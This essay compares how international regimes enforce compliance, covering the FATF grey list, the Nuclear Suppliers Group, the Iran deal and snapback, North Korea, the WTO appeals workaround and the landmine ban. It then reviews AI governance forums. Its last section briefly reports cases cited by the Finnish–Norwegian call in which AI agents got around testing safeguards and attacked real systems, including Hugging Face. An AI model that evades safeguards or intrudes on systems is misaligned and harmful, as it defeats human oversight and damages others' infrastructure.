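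The FATF asks governments to order extra checks and other countermeasures against blacklisted countries, but it asks for no such penalties against countries on the grey list. Banks react to a grey listing anyway, because customers in a listed country take more staff time to check and could expose the bank to fines. Some banks end the relationship, a practice known as de-risking. Investors may also treat the list as a quick guide to risk and move their money elsewhere. These private companies punish the country by acting to protect themselves, so the group is not tempted to waive a costly penalty. The FATF supplies the information they act on, much as Keohane expected of institutions.

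Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Separate estimates, which do not add up to the total, showed falls of 3.0% of GDP in foreign direct investment, 2.9% in purchases of shares and bonds, and 3.6% in other flows such as bank loans. They used quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They chose which of many possible influences to control for with a machine learning method called lasso, because countries often get into financial trouble for reasons unrelated to the FATF.

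The headline figure compares a quarter's inflows with the same quarter's output, so it equals 7.6% of annual GDP only if the fall lasts a full year. In a simpler analysis of the quarters around each listing, inflows dropped sharply and then recovered. Residents were sending more money abroad before the announcement, which suggests that some investors expected the listing or that the country was already in difficulty.

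Earlier studies disagreed about how much listing reduces financial flows. Kida and Paetzold cite one that found little systematic effect on bank flows to 38 tax havens, and another in which listed countries received 7 to 10% fewer cross-border payments. The political scientist Julia Morse found that bank inflows fell by about 15 to 16%. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Verastegui Lira, 2026) uses the timing of FATF announcements to isolate their effect and finds that inflows fall by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the time of listing. It also finds that only 40 to 70% of the loss returns after a country leaves the list, which fits the idea that banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. The studies measure different flows, so they don't yield a single figure, but most of the newer ones find that listing reduces them.

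This leverage probably depends heavily on the United States and Europe. To make payments in dollars or euros, a bank usually needs an account with a correspondent bank, a larger bank that has access to those currencies. American and European regulators supervise most of the large correspondents and can punish them severely. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion, largely because of weak controls on money laundering. Such penalties give banks good reason to avoid listed countries. Banks would have much less to fear from ignoring an identical list published by a group of states without major financial centres. No such group has tried, so nobody knows how much of the effect would remain.

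The FATF's grey list and blacklist work mainly on countries that need foreign banks more than foreign banks need them. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, but the FATF did not put it on the grey list. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia failed in 2023 and 2024. Brookings offers the FATF as a model for enforceable AI standards because non-compliance meant "blacklisting in the financial markets". That overstates what happens to most countries that fall short, and the model depends on an industry that already fears American and European regulators.

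### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and India

Exclusion also fails if a member sells valuable goods to the excluded state. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, breaking promises to Canada and the United States that it would use their nuclear exports only for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 participating governments. The group makes decisions by consensus and publishes guidelines, which are not legally binding, on the sale of nuclear materials, reactors and related equipment. Each government issues its own export licences, and the group cannot limit supply collectively. Participants do tell one another when they refuse to sell equipment that also has civilian uses, and the others are supposed to consult the refusing government before approving a similar sale.

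In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a stricter condition for most nuclear trade. A buyer without recognised nuclear-weapon status had to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises only states that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so India could not qualify. India also refused to open its military facilities. The rule therefore cut it off from most of the world's nuclear suppliers.

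Exclusion from nuclear trade hurt India, whose reactors were short of uranium by the mid-2000s, but it did not make India give up its weapons. India tested again in 1998 and never joined the NPT, evidently because it valued its arsenal more than the trade.

The United States then changed its policy in 2005, when President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to cooperate on civilian nuclear energy. For this cooperation to go ahead, the group had to exempt India from its rule. Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* describes the three-day meeting in Vienna in September 2008 at which the group decided on the exemption. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led calls to end nuclear trade with India if it tested again, and to forbid sales of the technologies for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel,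 which can also produce material for bombs. India demanded an exemption without such conditions.

Any of the six could have blocked the American draft. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest, while Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice telephoned foreign officials to win them over. They gave way after small changes to the text and a statement by India's foreign minister repeating that India would continue its voluntary halt to testing. One diplomat said afterwards that many participants had felt pressed into the decision by the Americans. New Zealand's minister, Phil Goff, told Scoop that his country had pushed for the strongest possible safeguards and "in the end we accepted the consensus reached". The veto gave these governments a chance to delay, but it did little to protect them from a powerful partner that could apply pressure in many other ways.

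The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) allows participants to sell India nuclear items for civilian facilities under IAEA inspection. It refers to India's commitments but contains no automatic cut-off if India breaks them. New Zealand declared that it expected the exemption to become void after another nuclear test, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements, but the text provides only for consultations. Because the group acts by consensus, a single supplier could now prevent it from restoring the ban. France and Russia already had preliminary agreements to sell to India, so each would have a commercial reason to object. American law, however, requires the United States to stop its own trade after an Indian test, unless the president intervenes.

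The holdouts got part of what they had wanted in 2011, when the group barred sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries outside the NPT. The Hindu reported that India's government objected that the 2008 exemption involved commitments on both sides and that India's partners had to honour theirs.

China, which had joined the group in 2004, also tested the guidelines by agreeing to build two more reactors in Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state outside the NPT. It claimed that an earlier contract covered the reactors. The United States disagreed, but the group had no means of stopping the sale. When India applied to join in 2016, China used the consensus rule to keep it out.

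## What happens when the strongest state stays outside or leaves

In 2008 the United States stayed in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and pressed the other members into changing a rule it no longer wanted. A powerful state can also leave an agreement, refuse to join it, or remain a member and stop it from working. The other members must then find out how much they can do without that state, as they have over Iran's nuclear programme, North Korea's weapons, the World Trade Organization's appeals court and the ban on landmines. The same questions apply to each case: who held the leverage, what the weaker members tried, and whose conduct changed.

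### The Iran deal without the United States

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% needed for weapons. It also agreed to hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and to accept more intrusive inspections. In return, the others lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions. The deal was only politically binding, but the UN Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231, which also ended UN sanctions.

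IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal's main limits. President Trump left the deal anyway in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, including secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies for dealing with Iran. European banks and manufacturers had to choose between their Iranian customers and access to the American market and the dollar, and nearly all the large ones stopped doing business with Iran. The EU updated a law that forbade European companies to obey the American sanctions, but it could not easily prove that a company had left Iran because of them. Trade in goods between the EU and Iran fell from €20.7 billion in 2017 to €5.1 billion in 2019, according to Euronews (2026).

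Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the American exit. In May 2019 it announced that it would abandon them in stages, 60 days apart, unless the remaining parties restored the economic benefits. In July it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and on enrichment, and in November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground plant. By January 2021 it was enriching to 20%. It then ended the additional inspections, and by April it was enriching to 60%.

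Reducing compliance in stages made sense as reciprocity, because at each stage Iran could still reduce it further and could reverse most of what it had done. But the Europeans could not give Iran what it was asking for, because American sanctions kept European companies out of Iran. According to the UK government, by May 2025 Iran held more than 40 times the permitted amount of enriched uranium.

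### A payment channel with little to pay for

Britain, France and Germany promised in August 2018 to keep payment channels with Iran open and its oil and gas exports flowing. In January 2019 they founded a state-owned company, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX), to make payments possible without the banks.

Suppose a German company sells medicine to an Iranian hospital, and an Italian company buys pistachios from an Iranian grower. INSTEX would have the Italian buyer pay the German seller, and a partner company in Tehran would have the hospital pay the grower. No money would move between Europe and Iran, so no bank with American business would have to handle such a transfer.

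Offsetting payments for imports against payments for exports works only if the two are of similar value. The United States cancelled its last waivers for Iranian oil in May 2019, and European purchases ended. Without oil, Europe sold Iran much more than it bought. In 2025, for example, the EU exported goods worth €3 billion to Iran and imported €0.8 billion, according to the European Commission, so offsetting could have covered only about a quarter of the exports. Someone had to supply euros to cover the shortfall, and Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down* reports that European governments never worked out how.

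INSTEX completed one transaction, the sale of about €500,000 worth of blood treatment medication in March 2020. Annual trade fell by more than 30,000 times that amount between 2017 and 2019. The company's owners, by then ten European governments, voted to dissolve it in March 2023.

Britain, France and Germany blamed Iran for the liquidation of INSTEX. In the UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), they said that demand from European exporters was strong and that Iran had blocked every later proposal for political reasons. According to the Financial Tribune, Iran's foreign ministry replied that Europe had committed itself to securing the nuclear deal's economic benefits and had itself proposed INSTEX as one way to do so. A Bourse & Bazaar article, whose author had helped propose such a company, puts most of the blame on Europe. It describes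 junior officials who knew little about trade with Iran, and finance ministries and central banks that were reluctant to weaken the effect of American sanctions.

Iran's obstruction probably explains why INSTEX completed only one transaction, but not why it left out oil, Iran's main export and the benefit Iran cared about most. With full Iranian cooperation, INSTEX would have handled more trade in medicine, which American sanctions already nominally exempted.

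### Pulling the legal trigger

The Europeans did have one strong legal power, the snapback procedure in Resolution 2231. A participant in the deal could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief. Britain or France could veto that resolution, so either could restore the sanctions even if other permanent members objected.

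The United States tried to use this procedure in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, including Britain and France, refused to accept that it still could. By leaving, the United States had lost the legal right to use it. The Europeans still had that right but had little of the economic power that the United States kept.

Britain, France and Germany's right to restore UN sanctions on Iran was due to expire on 18 October 2025, Al-Monitor (2025) reported. They told Iran they would do so by the end of August unless it resumed talks and inspections. They also appeared to want an account of its uranium enriched to 60%, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. They notified the UN Security Council on 28 August. Resolutions to prolong the sanctions relief failed in September, and the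 sanctions returned on the 27th. They include an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology and a freeze on certain assets.

Iran called the move void, arguing that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves. Russia's envoy made the same argument in TRT World's *Iran slams Europe over 'snapback' sanctions as UN chief calls for diplomacy*. The complaint has some merit, since Iran had not received the trade it bargained for, but it is weaker as a reading of Resolution 2231. The resolution requires only that a participant believe another has seriously failed to perform, and Iran had been openly exceeding the limits for six years. No court has ruled on the question.

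Under the snapback, no permanent member could veto the return of sanctions on Iran, but Russia and China have still been able to obstruct their oversight. A committee of the Security Council is supposed to oversee the sanctions, and the two states have refused to let it appoint a chair. In March 2026 the Council had to vote before it could hold a meeting on the subject, and the meeting was approved by 11 to 2 with two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*). The committee was still paralysed that September (Kossaify, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, 2026). A week later Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions, again with eleven members in favour (Euronews, *Russia, China block US push to maintain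 UN oversight of Iran sanctions*, 2026).

The effect of the restored sanctions on Iran's conduct is hard to isolate because other states had already used force. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, two months before the European notification, and a new war began on 28 February 2026. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), American officials read out a draft memorandum in June 2026 under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later said that fighting had resumed within 15 days and asked what use an agreement would be if it might not last two months, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*.

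The Europeans have not obtained the inspections or the accounting they asked for. On 18 November 2026, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said that Iran had given no information about its declared nuclear material since the June 2025 war (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026). Before that war, Iran held an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which by the IAEA's yardstick would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

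### From the IAEA's board to the Security Council

A nuclear case can also reach the Council by a route older than the snapback. States that join the NPT without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the director general, who passes it to the agency's board of 35 governments. The board can vote that the state is in non-compliance and call on it to correct the breach. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute, the board also reports the case to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The board can itself withhold the agency's technical help or suspend the state's privileges as a member, but any heavier penalty has to come from the Council.

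The statute requires the board to report non-compliance but sets no deadline. In June 2025, the board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) notes that the board then put off the report three times. On 9 September 2026, the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

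| Year of report | Reason | Response of the Security Council |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | North Korea refused inspectors access to two suspected waste sites | A resolution urging it to comply, without sanctions; China abstained |
| 2003 | North Korea expelled inspectors and announced that it was leaving the NPT | No resolution |
| 2006 | Iran did not cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities | A binding demand in July and sanctions in December |
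| 2026 | Iran did not remedy its non-compliance | Russia and China opposed the report and can veto any penalty |

The board used much the same procedure each time. The Council imposed sanctions only in 2006, when all five permanent members were prepared to accept them. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, calling the latest referral "an exercise in futility". The American ambassador to the IAEA defended it as a signal that safeguards are not optional, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Two weeks after the vote, Iran's president said his country would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement, which was no concession to the board.

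### North Korea and the neighbour that held back

After the Council did nothing in 2003, diplomats took the North Korean problem to a smaller group. The Six-Party Talks opened in Beijing that August with China, Japan, North Korea, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Unlike in the Iran deal, the strongest outside powers stayed until the end. North Korea, the country the others were trying to restrain, walked out, and China, which had the most leverage over North Korea, chose to use only part of it.

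In a joint statement of 19 September 2005, North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes and to return to the NPT "at an early date". The United States declared that it had no intention of attacking. North Korea's five negotiating partners said they were willing to supply it with energy, and all six countries agreed to proceed on the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action". They did not settle who would act first. They agreed to discuss giving North Korea a civilian reactor "at an appropriate time", but the next day North Korea said that it would not disarm until it had one.

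A separate American action then stalled the talks. That same month the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern. The authorities in Macau froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts, and other banks began to avoid North Korean business. North Korea refused to return to the talks until it got the money back. It tested missiles in July 2006 and its first nuclear device on 9 October.

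The Council responded within five days. Resolution 1718 banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury items. China voted for it but would not accept any authorisation of force, and said it would not stop and inspect cargo as the Americans wanted.

China was North Korea's largest trading partner and supplied most of its oil. It disliked the weapons programme, but was more worried about the likely results of severe pressure. If the North Korean state collapsed, refugees might cross the border, and China might border a united Korea allied with the United States. Because China did not want to apply such pressure, threatening to do so did not frighten North Korea much.

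The talks still produced an agreement in February 2007, when North Korea agreed to shut its reactor at Yongbyon, which produced plutonium for weapons, in return for fuel oil and the release of the frozen money. Inspectors confirmed the shutdown that July, and North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in June 2008. Japan withheld its share of the fuel because North Korea had not accounted for Japanese citizens it had abducted decades earlier. The parties then failed to agree in writing on how inspectors would check North Korea's declaration of its nuclear activities. In April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket, and the Council condemned the launch. North Korea said it would never take part in the talks again, expelled the inspectors and tested a second nuclear device in May.

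North Korea's reactor remained shut until 2013, so the agreement held back plutonium production for several years. But North Korea had also been building a uranium enrichment plant, which it showed to visiting American scientists in 2010. South Korea and Japan could offer or withhold fuel and money, but they had no substitute for Chinese pressure or for a credible American promise not to attack.

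China pressed much harder in 2017, after further tests, by backing UN bans on North Korean coal, iron, seafood and textiles and a cap on its oil imports. China's recorded imports from North Korea fell by nearly 90% the next year. North Korea paused its nuclear and long-range missile tests and held summits with the United States, but it kept its weapons. It had already tested six devices by then, so we can't infer from this what the same pressure might have achieved in 2005. The pressure also didn't last. In March 2024, Russia, which was buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

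### An appeals court for those who want one

The United States disabled the WTO's Appellate Body without leaving the organisation. The court had seven judges, who served four-year terms, and needed three to hear an appeal. The WTO's members appoint the judges by consensus, so any one member can block an appointment. American officials of both parties had complained for years that the court invented obligations nobody had negotiated and treated its own past rulings as binding. The first Trump administration blocked every appointment, and in December 2019 the number of judges fell to one. The Biden administration continued the blockade. By early 2025 the United States had rejected, more than 80 times, a proposal from some 130 WTO members to start filling the seats.

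A first-instance panel can still rule on a dispute, but its ruling has no legal effect while an appeal is pending. Because the appeals court has no judges, an appeal stays pending indefinitely. A losing government can therefore block the ruling by appealing "into the void", as trade lawyers put it, and the winner never gets permission to retaliate.

To get around this, the European Union, Canada, China and others used Article 25 of the WTO's existing agreement on disputes, which lets two governments settle a case by arbitration if both consent. In April 2020 they set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) under that article.

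1. Each participant promises in advance that, in a dispute with another participant, it will not appeal into the void.
2. If either side objects to a panel's ruling, it asks for arbitration instead.
3. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten review the legal questions, normally within 90 days.
4. Their award binds both sides, and the WTO's usual rules on compliance and retaliation apply to it.

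The arrangement began with about twenty participants, counting the EU as one. Japan joined in 2023, the Philippines in 2024, and Malaysia and the United Kingdom in 2025. By mid-2025 it covered over half of world trade and 57 WTO members, counting the EU's states individually. Neither the United States nor India had joined.

Arbitrators had issued only two awards under it by then. In December 2022 they largely upheld a ruling for the EU against Colombia's duties on frozen fries. In July 2025 they sided partly with the EU in a dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad. Those two awards in five years are only part of its effect, because a government that cannot escape a ruling has more reason to settle or accept it. Several disputes between participants ended this way. But an award does not guarantee compliance. In 2024 the EU complained that Colombia had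 not properly carried out the ruling on fries.

The MPIA does not stop non-members from blocking rulings by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. Indonesia lost a case to the EU over its nickel ore export ban in November 2022 and appealed the next month. India has done the same with rulings on sugar subsidies and electronics tariffs. Panels also ruled against the American steel and aluminium tariffs in December 2022, and the United States appealed within weeks. China, Norway and Switzerland, which had won three of those cases, all belonged to the MPIA but could not use it against the United States, a non-member.

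Turkey is a partial exception. It was not a participant, but in 2022 it agreed to arbitrate an appeal in a case the EU had brought over medicines. Turkey had its own case against the EU over steel, and the two governments made the same promise for both cases. Each could have blocked the other's case, so reciprocity secured the commitment that membership would otherwise have provided.

The EU has also tried to deter governments that have no such reason to cooperate. In 2021 it changed its law to let it retaliate against a country that loses a case and then appeals to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear appeals. In 2023 it consulted companies about using this power against Indonesia. A smaller MPIA member could pass a similar law, but its threat would be as weak as Antigua's.

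### The landmine ban

The landmine ban never had the support of the strongest states. Anti-personnel mines can maim civilians for decades after a war ends, but talks on restricting them in the mid-1990s required consensus and produced only modest limits. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited any government that wanted a complete ban to return to Ottawa and sign one within 14 months.

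The negotiators of the Mine Ban Treaty met in Oslo in September 1997 and agreed that a two-thirds majority could settle disputed points. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean Peninsula, a nine-year delay, permission to keep mines that protected its anti-tank weapons, and a right to withdraw during a war. The others refused, and 122 states signed that December without the United States. Russia and China also stayed out. Under a consensus rule, the group could not have agreed to anything stricter than the United States would accept. Proceeding without it allowed a stricter treaty, but one that did not cover some of the largest stockpiles in the world.

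Members of the convention may not use, make, keep or trade anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, though many have needed extensions to the clearance deadline. The convention has no permanent inspectorate, but campaigners publish a yearly report on every country, including non-members. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

Some evidence suggests that the ban affected states outside it. More than 50 countries once produced anti-personnel mines. A quarter of a century later, about a dozen still did or reserved the right to. Open international trade in the mines almost disappeared. The United States has hardly used them since the Gulf War of 1991. In 2014 President Obama prohibited their use outside the Korean Peninsula and said that the United States aimed to join the convention eventually. Since 2005 China has voted for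 the annual UN resolution supporting the ban, but it has not joined.

The treaty does not explain all of the United States' restraint on anti-personnel mines. The country stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, and it had other weapons that suited its way of fighting. Its policy has also changed from one president to the next. Trump lifted Obama's restrictions in 2020, and Biden restored them in 2022 but then approved a shipment of the mines to Ukraine in November 2024. Russia, another non-member, has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. States outside the treaty seem to have respected the ban mainly where mines were of little military use to them.

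No state had withdrawn from the convention before 2025. In March that year, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and on 1 April Finland announced that it would leave. All five countries border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they argued that they could not give up a weapon that Russia would use against them.

The convention allows a member to leave six months after giving notice, unless it is at war when the six months end. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Ukraine could not use this exit because it was already at war, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the convention, which the text does not provide for. Several members objected, but none imposed a penalty.

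Finland and Poland became full members only in 2012, when a land war with Russia seemed remote. The convention required little of a government that expected never to need mines, but much more of the same government after 2022. The ban applies whatever an enemy does, so members could not answer Russian mines with their own. This makes the ban clearer as a moral rule, but it gives Russia no reason to hold back. The military threat does not fully explain which states left, however, since Norway also borders Russia and decided to stay.

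### Where the weaker members could manage alone

| | Who held the leverage | What the weaker members tried | Whose conduct changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Iran deal** | The United States, through its market and the dollar | A payment channel, then the snapback | Iran complied, then breached in stages; the United States did not return |
| **Six-Party Talks** | China through trade; the United States through finance and military power | Fuel, money and diplomacy | North Korea shut one reactor for six years but kept its weapons |
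| **Appellate Body** | The United States, through the consensus rule and its market | Arbitration among willing members | Participants gave up the option of blocking rulings; the United States and India did not |
| **Landmine ban** | No member could coerce the United States, Russia or China | A treaty without them, and publicity | Members destroyed their stocks; some outsiders stopped exports; five members later left |

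The weaker members did not reverse the strongest state's decision in any of the three cases where it left, obstructed or stayed out. The United States has not rejoined the Iran deal, has not let the WTO fill the empty seats on its Appellate Body and has not signed the landmine ban. In the Six-Party Talks, China tightened its pressure only when it judged that doing so served its own interests.

The cases differ in whether the agreement needed something that only the strong state could supply. Canada and the EU can arbitrate a dispute about wine without the United States, and a government can destroy its own landmines whether or not the United States does the same. But Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear program in exchange for access to world trade and banking, and American law could take most of that access away. North Korea wanted security from the United States and feared losing China's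 support, and Japan and South Korea could not replace either.

The foreign policy scholar Emma Ashford argued in a September 2026 GZERO Media article that middle powers achieve most when they do not confront the United States or China directly, and that "the narrower the issue they focus on", the better their chances. The MPIA fits both points. INSTEX was narrower still, since it handled only humanitarian goods, but it failed because its purpose was to weaken an American policy. Avoiding confrontation with the strong state therefore seems to matter more than keeping the issue narrow, although four cases can't establish this.

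Arrangements that need nothing from the strongest state can still fail if another country makes it dangerous for members to comply. The five governments that left the landmine ban did so because of the Russian army on their borders, not because the United States had stayed out, and American membership would not have removed that army. The MPIA has not faced a comparable test. A participant that loses a case may have to change a tariff or a subsidy, but this seldom threatens its survival.

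## What today's AI forums commit states to

Many of the governments that built a substitute appeals court without the United States, or banned landmines without Russia and China, are now negotiating over frontier AI. Since 2023 they have issued many declarations, most of which create no legal duty. The table covers the main ones up to late November 2026.

| Forum | Members | Legal force | What states must do | Monitoring | If a state falls short |
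|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI summits** | 28 states and the EU in 2023; over 80 states in 2026 | None | Cooperate on research and testing | None | No penalty |
| **Council of Europe convention** | States that ratify, from any region | Binding | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Reports to a conference of the parties | Talks between parties; remedies at home |
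| **G7 Hiroshima process** | G7 states; about 20 companies in the first round | None | Encourage companies to follow a code | Companies report on themselves | No penalty |
| **UN panel and Global Dialogue** | Open to all UN members | None | Nothing specific | Experts study AI, not compliance | Nothing to breach |
| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | China's proposal of 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
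| **Call for Control** | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission's president | None | Nothing specific | None | Nothing to breach |
| **Paris call** | Six states and ten companies, by most counts | Political | Build a common testing framework, share warnings, protect whistleblowers | Published test results | No penalty |
| **US–China dialogue and channel** | Two states | Political | Meet and keep a line open | None announced | The other side can stop talking |
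| **Shenzhen understanding** | Two states | Oral | Keep humans involved in military decisions | None announced | The other side can do the same |

### From Bletchley to Geneva

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration in which they resolved to identify the risks of frontier AI together and to develop their own policies for dealing with them.

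The most specific promise came at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, and to prepare proposals for the next summit, in France. China attended but did not sign. The Paris summit of February 2025 ended without any thresholds, and no government faced consequences. About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. US Vice President JD Vance warned the meeting that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

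At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the United States, China and about 80 other countries (counts vary) signed a text that dealt largely with access to AI and pointed to voluntary initiatives. This fits Underdal's rule that requiring everyone's agreement lowers ambition, although summit hosts also chose different subjects, and India cared more about development than about frontier risks. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027.

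Companies have made firmer promises at these summits than governments have. In Seoul, 16 developers, later joined by four more, agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. By the end of 2025, about a dozen had published such a policy. Each company chooses its own level and judges whether its models have reached it.

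The summits also produced an international scientific report on AI risks, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a network of government bodies that test models. The United States belongs to the network, but China does not. The report and the network provide the sort of information that Keohane expected from institutions, but the network studies how models behave, and nobody has asked it to check whether governments keep their commitments.

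### One treaty and one questionnaire

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join the treaty, and the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain and the EU have signed it. It takes effect only after five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. No signatory had done so a year after it opened.

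A party to the convention must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, require risk assessments, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Each party reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Parties that disagree are supposed to negotiate, and the conference cannot impose fines.

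The convention was not designed for the dangers that most of the later forums worry about. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out most research and development on systems not yet in use, so a company could train a dangerous model without the treaty applying. A state can apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". A government that already has decent human rights law may have little to change.

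The G7's Hiroshima process, which began in 2023, is aimed at AI developers. G7 leaders endorsed a voluntary code of eleven actions, such as testing models before release, reporting their limitations and protecting them from theft. Since February 2025 the OECD has collected and published companies' answers to a questionnaire on how they follow the code. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. This resembles the reporting stage of the Paris climate agreement but lacks its expert review, so no outside inspector verifies the answers. The governments themselves have promised only to encourage companies to take part.

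### The UN's two bodies and China's proposal

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write reports that may inform policy but not prescribe it. At the dialogue, governments and others discuss non-military AI, and the co-chairs summarise the discussion. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

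The United States opposed even this panel. The Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. American opposition did not stop the panel from working. In September it warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. A strong state can't easily block a body that needs nothing from it, but the panel needs access to unreleased models to study them closely, and most of those belong to American companies.

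In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He presented the organization as a way to coordinate rules and share AI technology with developing countries. The proposal contained no limits on frontier models and no means of inspecting them. If China shared technology through the organization, states would have a reason to join, and China would gain some leverage over those that did.

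### The Finnish–Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, at the start of the UN's annual leaders' meeting, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a statement of less than a page, published in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It opens with AI's benefits, then refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face during a test in July. The leaders declare that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that countries must develop and use it in line with international law.

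They then ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise. They ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

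The word "mandatory" is stronger than the language around it, but it appears in a request to companies. Only a government can make testing mandatory, and none of the signatories promised to do so. Germany could allow a company to release an untested model next year without breaking any commitment, though it would look inconsistent. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement also creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that the statement does not explicitly ask for a slowdown.

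Reports disagree about how many countries signed. Aguirre refers to 22 countries, but the Finnish list has 22 people on it. They represent 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives the total as 20. The countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates signed through their foreign ministers.

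The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that did not sign the leaders' call for global AI safeguards. The signatories' main weakness is that American and Chinese companies develop most frontier models. The signatories control large markets, and some proposals for a middle-power coalition would use access to those markets as leverage, but the call includes no threat to restrict that access.

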